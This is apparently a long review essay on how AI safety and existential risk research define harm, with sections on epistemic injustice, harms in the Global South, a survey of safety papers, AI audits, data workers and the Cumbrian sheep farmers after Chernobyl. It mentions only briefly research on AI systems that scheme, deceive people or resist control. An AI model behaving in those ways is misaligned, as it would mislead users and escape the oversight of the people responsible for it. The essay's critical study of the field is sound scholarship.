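The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses. Exposure is how much the two meet, such as how many people live in those houses near the fault. Because risk is the product of the three, a moderate hazard can produce a large risk, and a government can reduce the risk without reducing the hazard.

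Under this formula, the welfare system matters as a vulnerability. In a pandemic, families without payments have to go out to work when they should stay at home. People who were refused payments by a machine and found no official willing to listen may also distrust what officials tell them about a vaccine. Liu and colleagues list failing institutions and distrust of authorities among the weaknesses that could turn a survivable disaster into an existential one.

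But they largely keep Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, and consider more paths that could lead to it. The families' hunger therefore counts only to the extent that it makes a global collapse more likely, and in a small, remote country that contribution might be close to zero. The formula includes the welfare system as a possible cause of harm to humanity but leaves out the harm to the families.

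Counting the families for their own sake means applying the formula to a different outcome, such as the survival of the people who depend on the payments. The hazard is then a wrong decision by the software. Vulnerability is high if the families have no savings and no court will hear them, and exposure is high if a whole region relies on the same system. The software would pose a far smaller risk in a country with tribunals and food banks.

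### Harms in the Global South

Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that people there face military, economic and environmental risks from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones that existential risk researchers predict.

Their military argument is that richer countries develop autonomous weapons and use them mostly in the Middle East and Africa. They cite a 2021 United Nations report on the use of such weapons against retreating forces in Libya. They also cite civilian deaths from drones, but these are weaker evidence about AI because a person decides to fire in most drone strikes.

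The economic argument is about work that companies in rich countries have moved abroad. If machines can do this work more cheaply at home, whole regions could lose their income, and many of them have no safety net. Singh and Vale give the example of call centres in the Philippines. They cite a 2021 Bloomberg report that chatbot use had risen from less than 10% of the time before the Covid pandemic to almost 25%, and could reach 35% by the end of that year. These figures measure the industry's use of chatbots and don't count job losses.

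Singh and Vale point to the environmental damage from mining materials for AI hardware and from the resulting electronic waste, much of which ends up in countries with poorly funded regulators. They expect this damage to drive people from their homes.

These harms are serious, but the essay does not establish that they match extinction in magnitude, because it does not estimate how many people would die or how long the damage would last. Singh and Vale's argument is stronger when it uses Bostrom's own categories. Bostrom later counted a future as existential if humanity reaches the height of its technology in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. Singh and Vale ask why that should not include a future in which people escape a hostile superintelligence by accepting ecological collapse and widespread misery among the vulnerable. To qualify on Bostrom's terms, that outcome would have to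 be irreversible, and Singh and Vale mostly assert that it would be.

Singh and Vale do not use the vocabulary of epistemic injustice. Hermeneutical injustice would be the wrong term for what their essay describes, because people in Libya and the Philippines have words for air strikes and unemployment. Contributory injustice fits better, since concepts such as vulnerability and exposure were available and the charge would be that influential researchers declined to use them. Citation counts offer some evidence for this. According to *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's paper on the field's methods, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, against 24 for *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues. But researchers had had much longer to cite Bostrom's papers, and the editors who reprinted the 2018 paper in a 2024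 anthology describe its approach as widely adopted. Researchers seem to have been slow to take up the concepts, which is a weaker charge than refusing to use them.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) focuses more on what safety institutes test than on existential risk. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, argues that the institutes concentrate on model risk, such as whether a system can deceive people or help to make a biological weapon, while many of the harms in Africa are deployment risks. A model can pass every test for model risk in London and still do damage in a country with different institutions.

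The standard remedies also depend on those institutions. A transparency report protects people only if journalists can read it, a regulator has the power to act on it and a court will enforce the result. Orembo's examples of deployment risk include an automated welfare system with no appeal, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and credit scoring that quietly shuts out informal workers. Orembo names these as types of harm but documents no specific cases. The article does cite evidence on translation, from a United Nations scientific panel that reported machines translating antibiotics as insecticides.

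Orembo considers the frontier risks legitimate, but also calls deployment risks existential because of their "slow violence", meaning harm that builds up too gradually for any single event to draw attention. Slowness helps explain why testers overlook a harm, but does not make it existential. Orembo's case for testing medical translation is just as good without calling the risks existential.

This too is closer to contributory than to hermeneutical injustice, although Orembo uses neither term. Orembo has the concepts and publishes them, so the question is whether the institutes use them. But the people whom the software harms may have a gap in their understanding. For example, a Nairobi street trader's bank might refuse her a loan because of a score calculated from her phone records. If she has never heard of such scores, she may blame the clerk or herself, much as Wendy Sanford took postnatal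 depression for a personal failing. If traders also have no say in how lenders describe their decisions, she suffers a hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense.

One work in this debate does use the term itself. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of utopia and doom nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately conceptualises what AI may do to the Global South. If that is right, adding "present harms" to a safety agenda would not be enough, because the available list of those harms would also be a poor fit. Its example, the misinformation campaigns in Kenya before large language models arrived, does not settle the point, because Kenyans and foreigners alike can call those campaigns misinformation. Showing a hermeneutical gap would require explaining what that word fails to capture.

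### Whose potential and whose humanity

Bostrom's definition includes the loss of humanity's "potential", so anyone who uses it needs some idea of what people could and should become. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the field took its idea from a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. They break the approach down into a set of beliefs:

- **Transhumanism** holds that it would be valuable to develop beyond present human nature, for example into digital minds.
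- **Total utilitarianism** holds that we should make the sum of well-being as large as possible, which favours a future with enormous numbers of happy beings.
- **Strong longtermism** holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Suppose people live for another billion years in peace and equality, with roughly today's technology. By this standard, their history would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be, even though many people would call such a future a success.

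The beliefs also affect how researchers rank the harms they do count. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation of Bostrom's that assumes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist, or an expected 10⁵² future people. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³² lives. Bostrom states a lower figure, 10²⁰ lives, but both are far larger than the eight billion or so people alive today. By this reasoning, even a welfare reform that saved everyone on Earth would be worth less than that tiny reduction in risk.

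Cremer and Kemp object that nobody knows such tiny probabilities well enough to multiply by them. They compare the argument to the pitch of a con man who promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet, on the grounds that he might be a wizard. Researchers who worry about AI usually reply that they put the chance of catastrophe this century far higher, so they don't need the calculation. For AI, this reply is fair if one trusts their estimates, but it doesn't address the definition of potential.

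More recent definitions try to avoid taking sides. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "humanity's longterm potential" and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because we cannot tell whether humanity's potential is safe before we know what it consists of. They concede that the problem is much smaller for extinction, which people with very different values would want to avoid. They recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

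Cremer and Kemp object that a few people at wealthy institutions decided what "potential" means for everyone. This describes hermeneutical marginalisation, which does not automatically lead to hermeneutical or contributory injustice. A farmer in Bolivia who wants a modest and stable future can say so clearly. It would be contributory injustice if researchers knew of such views and kept "technological maturity" as the measure without giving a reason. Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the concept is narrow is incomplete. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, and say that no one knows how the wider public would answer.

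The word "humanity" raises a similar difficulty. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) discusses Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a security matter, as states treat their own survival. Leaders who declare that survival is at stake claim the right to take exceptional measures, and Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Speaking of a single "humanity" also hides that some people produce far more of the danger and others are far more exposed to it. Past empires also excluded some peoples from humanity by calling them savages.

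Hobson and Corry's main example is the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a civilisation-destroying technology. Under such a policy, a welfare database that records every citizen's payments and movements might become a safety measure, and a right of appeal might be seen as a gap in the defences. Hobson and Corry warn of this kind of danger but report no case of it, and they credit Sears with drawing attention to the issue. Their argument is mostly about power. To the extent that it is about knowledge, the injustice would be contributory, because excluded peoples have long described what others did to them in the name of civilisation, and planners of existential security could consult them.

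### Peoples whose world has already ended

Some Indigenous writers question whether the catastrophe is still to come. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, which is about climate change, not AI, the Potawatomi scholar Whyte quotes another scholar, Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse". Colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through ruined ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures, all disasters that many people dread from climate change. In the nineteenth century, relocation took Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different.

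The definition of extinction also affects which losses count. Whyte reports conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, about peoples whom colonial rule cut off from a plant or animal central to their lives. For them, the loss is comparable to the extinction of the species. A biologist would not list the species as extinct, because it still lives elsewhere.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world is supposed to be ending in popular books about human extinction and global catastrophe. They conclude that these books are really about securing white futures. That claim about motive needs more support than the books' lack of attention to colonialism, since an author can neglect the subject through ignorance and still want everyone to survive. Mitchell and Chaudhury also draw on Black and Indigenous visions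 of more just futures. *Apocalypse from below* describes a recent group of political theorists who also find value outside the standard story and defend apocalyptic thinking against those who consider it simply dangerous.

The Indigenous argument is the clearest candidate for contributory injustice in this debate. Indigenous writers have a developed account of what it is like to live after a catastrophe, and existential risk researchers had access to the concept from the beginning. Bostrom gives genocide as an example of a local terminal risk and notes that it "happened to several Indian nations". The shared vocabulary therefore already had a category for these events, but Bostrom ranked it below existential risk.

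Whether that was an injustice depends on Bostrom's reasons. If his reason is that the destruction of one people leaves others alive, it concerns scope and applies equally to every people. It is harder to justify ignoring what survivors know about subjects that existential risk researchers study, such as how a society loses control of its future. Whyte describes Anishinaabe communities in which authority moved between clans, families and villages with the seasons, until American settlers imposed laws meant to end this way of governing. The conquerors were human, so the lessons for AI are uncertain, but few people have better evidence about permanent disempowerment than the survivors. Researchers do at least know of the criticism, since *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, reports the complaint that work on extinction neglects continuing catastrophes among Indigenous peoples.

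Whyte's article also contains a reason to care about extinction. It describes deciding what to do by imagining what one's ancestors and descendants would say. Extinction would end that conversation, which survivors of an apocalypse could continue.

### Reasons to keep the narrow definition

An AI that killed everyone would kill Halima's patients as well as institute staff in London, so the fear of extinction is not inherently a Northern interest, even if the people who study it mostly live in the North. Several of the critics agree, and some writers argue that frontier risks threaten the Global South in particular. The argument that everyone shares the risk works well for extinction but is much weaker for "curtailed potential", where people disagree about what there is to lose.

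A second problem for the critics is that a category has to exclude something to be useful. A donor might set aside $10 million to reduce existential risk. If lost jobs, polluted rivers and unfair credit scores all count as existential, the label no longer helps her choose between grants, and she needs another standard.

Stretching the word "existential" also hides differences in what people can do about a harm. At the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, as Wang recounts, the American vice-president Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked "is that not existential for her?" The question makes the listener take the woman seriously, but what she needs is a police officer, a court order and a website that removes the pictures. Similarly, a government can repair its welfare software after people complain, as long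 as it gives them a way to do so. A plan for preventing extinction, however, has to work before anything has gone wrong.

These are good reasons to keep "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, but they do not support the idea that smaller threats matter little, or show that AI safety should limit itself to existential risk.

### A broader definition of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a definition that most researchers would accept if asked. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They find that many in the field do not follow it in practice. Some treat catastrophes from future systems as the real subject (the "Catastrophic Conception"), and others recognise only engineering methods (the "Engineering Conception").

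They judge the three definitions by two tests: whether they explain what the accepted research has in common, and whether they help to reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that much standard safety research has no special link to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for bombs because both were in the text it learned from. Methods for making a model reliable or understanding its inner workings apply to both problems. Some predicted catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democracy, are larger versions of harms social researchers already study.

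On the second count, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare communities organised around each definition. They argue that people who choose projects and advisers by how much harm they can prevent will do better than people who first rule out every harm that is not catastrophic. Work on catastrophes would then lose its automatic priority, they say, but would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

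This answer assumes that the people in charge can judge which projects prevent the most harm. But they cannot count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, as they can the victims of a faulty welfare system. People working in a broad field might therefore drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and a donor could reasonably protect some money for catastrophic risk. That donor could also make the opposite error by trusting speculative estimates too much. The Safety Conception opens the field to both kinds of work but cannot guarantee a fair comparison between them.

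Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition does not cover everything in the welfare case either. They defend it against the charge of triviality by listing what it leaves out, such as questions about power, legitimacy, and justice for people whom AI has already harmed. The list includes some work on recourse, which gives people an explanation of an automated decision and perhaps a way to challenge it. A project to make the welfare software less error-prone is plainly AI safety by this definition. But Orembo's example is about the lack of an appeal, and a project to win the families a hearing may not qualify if its aim is justice rather than fewer errors.

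In practice the two projects overlap, since appeals reveal errors, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one piece of work to belong to several fields. Their proposal is also compatible with the narrow definition of existential risk. An institute can study both wrong doses in Hausa and the risk of extinction, call both safety, and call only the second existential. But it would be unfair for it to present its mission as AI safety in general and then turn Halima away because extinction is not at stake.

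### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Singh and Vale end their essay with this claim. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that makes the same claim under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public from immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.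 All participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Participants who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause existential harm about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used that scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, this effect disappeared. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

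The disappearance of the earlier result should be treated with a little caution, because the third experiment did not exactly repeat the second. Half of the second experiment's participants were British, while all of the third's were American. But a sample of 4,800 should have revealed any large distracting effect of five alarming headlines on American readers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also suggests that the public is not especially moved by the risk of extinction. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective.

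These experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim for ordinary readers in two rich countries, but they provide little evidence about the people who set agendas. A participant can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, because rating one highly doesn't limit the rating of the other. A donor who spends a million dollars on one project cannot spend it on another, and a testing team has limited hours. Hoes words the finding carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

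Large grants for work on existential risk also do not prove that anyone has been distracted from present harms. *Democratising Risk* reports that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, not all of it about existential risk. Without that cause, the money might have gone to malaria nets or stayed in the bank, and never reached a family with a welfare complaint. A better test would track whether institutions' work on present harms shrank after they took up existential risk, compared with similar institutions that did not. It would also have to include ministries and funders in the Global South, where a government with three AI specialists would lose a third of its capacity for other AI work if it assigned one of them to extinction risk.

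## What AI safety research accepts as evidence, and where lived experience fits

If an institute agrees to treat wrong doses in Hausa as a safety problem, it still has to decide what would prove that a chatbot gives them. It could put a fixed set of questions to the chatbot and count the mistakes. It could also watch patients use it, study the records of a clinic that relies on it, or take the word of a nurse like Halima. The largest survey of published work suggests that AI safety researchers depend heavily on fixed sets of questions and rarely use the other methods.

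### How safety papers support their claims

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology, and three cover AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers in two stages, based on their titles and abstracts.

In the first stage, a model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability of ordinary systems, or everything else. When the class was unclear, it kept the paper as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers but not recover them. This left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, a model with longer instructions dropped the papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue. It also recorded what evidence the rest used and whose harm they mentioned. The final set had 2,182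 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Audits of AI systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |

An automated metric is a score that a computer calculates without asking anyone, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. A paper can use several kinds of evidence, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

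11.3% of the safety papers mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 77 ethics papers that name these communities, 21% use evidence from participants and 19% use evidence from deployed systems. Researchers have therefore often documented harm to these communities with evidence that safety papers hardly use.

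Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They do not use the term epistemic injustice. The form that fits best would be contributory injustice, since researchers in a neighbouring field already have methods for documenting harm to people. But it is not clear from the counts why safety researchers seldom use these methods, and someone studying how a neural network stores facts does not need interviews.

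### How far to trust the counts

A second model from another developer repeated the work on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of the first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper. They agreed on 85% of the decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough, which is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers passed and two careless judges would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

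κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for this decision was 0.46, which means the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The implied chance agreement was about 72%. The models agreed much more strongly on whether a paper names Black communities, with a kappa of 0.91. One of the two authors reviewed the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and kept the original label for 96 of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the data.

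Titles and abstracts also leave out details. A researcher may interview fifty people but mention only the main result in the abstract. These omissions affect both fields, so they cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the gap between them.

A more serious problem is that some results follow from the definitions. Under the classification instructions, work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro accept that the finding "race research is classified as ethics" is "partly true by construction", but answer that three other measures do not depend on the class labels: how often safety papers discuss race, what vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where they publish.

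The first of these depends on the labels, which decide which papers count as safety papers. The other two are better. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of the 254 found that safety measures cause it. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. 55% of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers.

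The 11.3% figure also needs careful interpretation because the model was instructed not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore count as mentioning no harm to anyone. This problem affects the figures on evidence less, since no definition of safety requires researchers to avoid using participants.

The study is also about race, not the Global South. A paper on medical errors in Hausa might never use the word "Black". The nearest measure is a category for ethics papers mainly about Global South or decolonial perspectives, which contains 42 of the 4,226. Each paper had only one main category, so a study of unfair lending in India could have been classified under fairness instead. The safety topics included no such category, so the study provides no comparable count for safety.

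### Twenty-eight papers on catastrophe

Silva and Oduro were surprised that so little of the safety research concerned catastrophes. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 14 were mainly about AI systems that scheme or deceive, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 about controlling systems that might resist it, and 1 about biological risks, for a total of 28 papers, or 1.3%.

They define research on catastrophic risk too narrowly by counting only the 28 papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the most common topic, with 761 papers. Some researchers work on it because they hope to detect systems that hide their aims. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, which is supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Work on both topics can help prevent a catastrophe even when catastrophe is not its main subject.

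Conference papers also represent only part of the field. The survey left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new tests often appear. Krueger found that some safety researchers see no need for conferences. Much of the evidence that governments use also comes from elsewhere. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), for example, relies on data from the research group Epoch AI and the testing organisation METR for its charts of AI progress.

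The same gap could hide evidence that comes from people. AI companies run "uplift" trials, in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and publish many of the results themselves. A count of conference papers would miss this research with human participants. However, the volunteers are there to help measure a model's capabilities, and they usually have nothing to report about how it has affected them.

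The 28 papers also weaken one defence of the field's methods, which is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. That is a fair reason for research on takeovers to lack testimony, but 422 of the safety papers are about attacking models to find their weaknesses, and 398 are about training models to behave as intended. Much of this work concerns the kind of chatbot that more than a billion people use every week, according to the UN panel, and some of those people could say where the safeguards fail.

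### Why numbers carry authority

Automated metrics are cheap, and anyone with the same model can repeat the test. Widder's interviews, mostly with technologists in North America and Europe, suggest that metrics also appeal because colleagues take numbers more seriously. One engineer disliked filling in a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails, because someone else might answer the questions differently. His team was building software to calculate the answers instead.

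Another of Widder's interviewees, a woman of colour, worked on virtual reality software in which users saw white hands in place of their own. She wanted users to be able to choose the colour. She first cited research on how inclusive design brings users back. When that failed, she told her team what it was like to see white hands where hers should be, though she worried that they would attribute her reaction to a quirk of her identity. Colleagues told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and the team made the hands grey.

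Widder draws on Dotson's work on epistemic oppression to argue that ethics work gains authority from numbers "in equal and opposite measure" to the authority that lived experience loses. The interviews do not show that the gain equals the loss. The woman's published research also failed to persuade her team, so they may not have wanted to pay for the feature. Her case is good evidence that a company can refuse to count an employee's experience of its product as evidence of demand because it counts only demand from paying customers.

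Measurements and lived experience can also support each other. Joy Buolamwini began studying facial recognition after software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. That experience led her to measure, with Timnit Gebru, how error rates differed by gender and skin type. Witnesses cited their results before the US Congress, and the results persuaded people who had never had the problem. Widder considers this kind of work crucial and does not want researchers to stop counting, but proposes "humble technical practices", in which researchers say openly what their numbers leave out and direct readers to people who know about it.

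Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, defend measurement more strongly. They argue that nobody changes what hasn't been counted, and cite Charles Booth's maps of poverty in Victorian London, which turned what polite society had dismissed as anecdote into data. They work for Eticas, which audits AI systems, so measurement is their job. But one of their own audits gives a good example of a number that misled people.

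### Audits and languages

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The model drew on 280 pieces of information about each child and covered 3.9 million children. Its developers reported an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This means that if you compare a child the state later separated from their family with one it did not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time.

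A caseworker might easily take this to mean that the model is right about 94% of children. About 3 in every 1,000 children entered a separation programme, and the system suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores, who included 73% of the separated children. In a group of 100,000, it would therefore flag 5,000 children, of whom about 219 would be separated, and miss about 81 others who would also be separated.

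The choice of what to predict was a worse problem. The government wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but the developers trained the model to predict separation because that was the outcome it predicted best. If a child suffers abuse and the authorities never hear of it, the records show no separation, and a low score is counted as correct. The mistake can't be found from those records alone, though a teacher or neighbour who knows the child could point it out.

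Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia in the past decade. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 algorithms. The pair found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

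The researchers conducted some of the audits themselves, and they may have missed work in local languages or in ministry archives. They also exclude journalism and policy studies, which are more common. Still, the true number of audits would have to be many times higher to change their conclusion. They attribute the shortage more to a lack of funders who demand audits than to a lack of skill. They do not use the term, but this would be a distributive epistemic injustice, because whoever pays for evidence decides which populations it covers.

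Laboratory tests leave a similar gap. The United Nations panel reports that evidence on the effects of AI is concentrated in rich, English-speaking settings. Developers build and test models in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* reports that researchers have validated medical AI almost exclusively in languages such as English and Chinese.

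The panel's examples come from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In the error that Orembo cites, "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" became "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A crude metric that counts matching words would score that translation five out of six, but any patient who read it would know that something had gone badly wrong.

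These examples show that dangerous errors happen, but the panel gives no rate for them. It also does not conclude that AI cannot work in smaller languages. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and the panel advises adapting and testing systems for each setting before anyone relies on them. This work requires people who speak the language and know the clinic.

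### The people who label the data

People have to provide examples of hateful content before a chatbot can learn to refuse hateful requests. Data workers label texts and images, compare a model's answers and correct its mistakes. Content moderators decide what a platform should remove, and their decisions can become training data too. Companies hire many of these workers in the Global South.

Safety researchers depend on data workers' judgement, both to train models and to build the automated metrics that test them. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, in *The Problems with Proxies*, point out that the people who collect and label data know it most intimately but are often left out of important discussions. D'Ignazio, Suárez Val and Suresh (2026) write that data workers are often treated as "interchangeable units". In their own project, journalists and activists helped work out how to label news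 about gender-related violence.

Some workers have described the job publicly. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled violent and sexual texts to make ChatGPT less toxic. One man told the magazine that he kept having visions of a scene he had read, and said, "That was torture."

*Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the Distributed AI Research Institute and two German partners launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in July 2024. The project invites workers to study their own workplaces, an idea it takes from a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote for workers in 1880. In one of its reports, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan describes African moderators whose work left them with mental illness and drug dependency.

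The organisers gave the worker-researchers twenty questions as a starting point. According to *Rethinking the inquiry*, an article from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, one worker-researcher replied that asking colleagues about their pay was redundant because everyone earned roughly the same. The correction is small, but an academic might have spent weeks collecting the answers.

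In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) set out the method and argue that workers' voices are largely absent from research about them. Workers plausibly have "epistemic authority" on their working conditions, but not on everything about AI. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika call data workers the "uncredited architects" of AI, which overstates their control. A moderator in Nairobi knows which posts the rules made her delete and which cases the rules did not fit, but she cannot see what a model later learned from her decisions.

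What she does know can still matter for safety. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes how the threat of non-payment makes workers in the Global South suppress their own judgement and guess "what the requester wants". Suppose a company asks three Kenyan workers whether a phrase in Sheng, a Nairobi slang, is hateful. All three know it as an ethnic slur. They also know that the company's answer key treats it as harmless and that the company does not pay for answers that differ from the key, so all three mark it as harmless.

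The company now records perfect agreement, which it may take as a sign of good data. It trains a filter on the labels and tests it against more labels from the same process, so the filter gets an excellent score even though it lets the slur through. A researcher who looked only at the metrics would have no reason to suspect a problem, but any of the three workers could have quickly explained it.

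This resembles testimonial smothering, like the silence of Cremer and Kemp's private supporters, but both have more to do with money. Some workers risk more than lost pay. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which four participants examined how companies label data for content moderation. They pointed out that queer workers who spend the day reading homophobic abuse may live in places where explaining their distress would put them in danger. The participants were discussing a scenario, so we can't tell from the workshop how common this is, but they identified a reason a staff survey might miss it.

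### Epistemic exploitation

Following Pohlhaus, Mollema defines epistemic exploitation as coercively extracting a person's epistemic labour for the benefit of others. A typical victim is a workplace's only Black employee, whose colleagues keep asking her to explain racism. Teaching them takes work and often leaves her somewhat worse off, while they benefit. Mollema widens the idea to cover anyone who takes unfair advantage of another person's weak position as a knower.

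Mollema mentions data labelling as an example of uncredited epistemic labour but not of exploitation, and it is not obvious that it qualifies as exploitation. Accountants and engineers also sell their judgement to employers who profit from it, and most of them are not exploited. Data labellers' low pay may be exploitation of the ordinary kind, which would be just as bad if they were packing boxes.

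The epistemic kind requires that the employer use power over a worker to control what she offers as knowledge. The three Kenyan workers fit this description if they badly need the money and can't find other work. The company profits from their reputation as native speakers while its payment rule stops them from saying what native speakers know. Workers who could easily find a similar job would have a weaker complaint. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. People in that position may have very little power to refuse.

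Research on lived experience can exploit the people who contribute to it. FES criticises academics who take information from people without benefiting them, and Widder notes that people harmed by AI often tell their stories without pay to researchers who are paid to collect them. If an institute asked Halima to spend thirty unpaid hours explaining her notebook, and she agreed because her patients would suffer otherwise, the institute would be taking advantage of her concern for them.

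### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known study of how experts treat local knowledge is about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Cumbrian hills. In June the British government stopped farmers in the affected area from moving or selling their sheep. Its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the last restrictions didn't end until 2012.

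The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and published the best-known account in his 1992 paper *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*. The scientists had assumed that caesium would bind to the soil and stay out of the grass, as it does in clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills it did not bind, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers did not know the chemistry either, but they knew a lot about sheep. Officials advised them to keep the animals longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but the farmers knew this would strip pasture they needed later in the year. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts of bentonite, to test whether the mineral would lock up the caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned in, which would spoil the results. Wynne reports that the scientists later gave up the experiment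 for much the same reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had been right.

The two sides also disagreed about where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had burned in 1957. They remembered how little the authorities had told them about that fire. Officials said the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. According to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

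The farmers' experience was excellent evidence about grazing and how sheep behave, and it gave them good reason to doubt official reassurances. But they could not tell from experience how much of the caesium came from Sellafield. That required measurement, because caesium from a burning reactor can't be seen or tasted.

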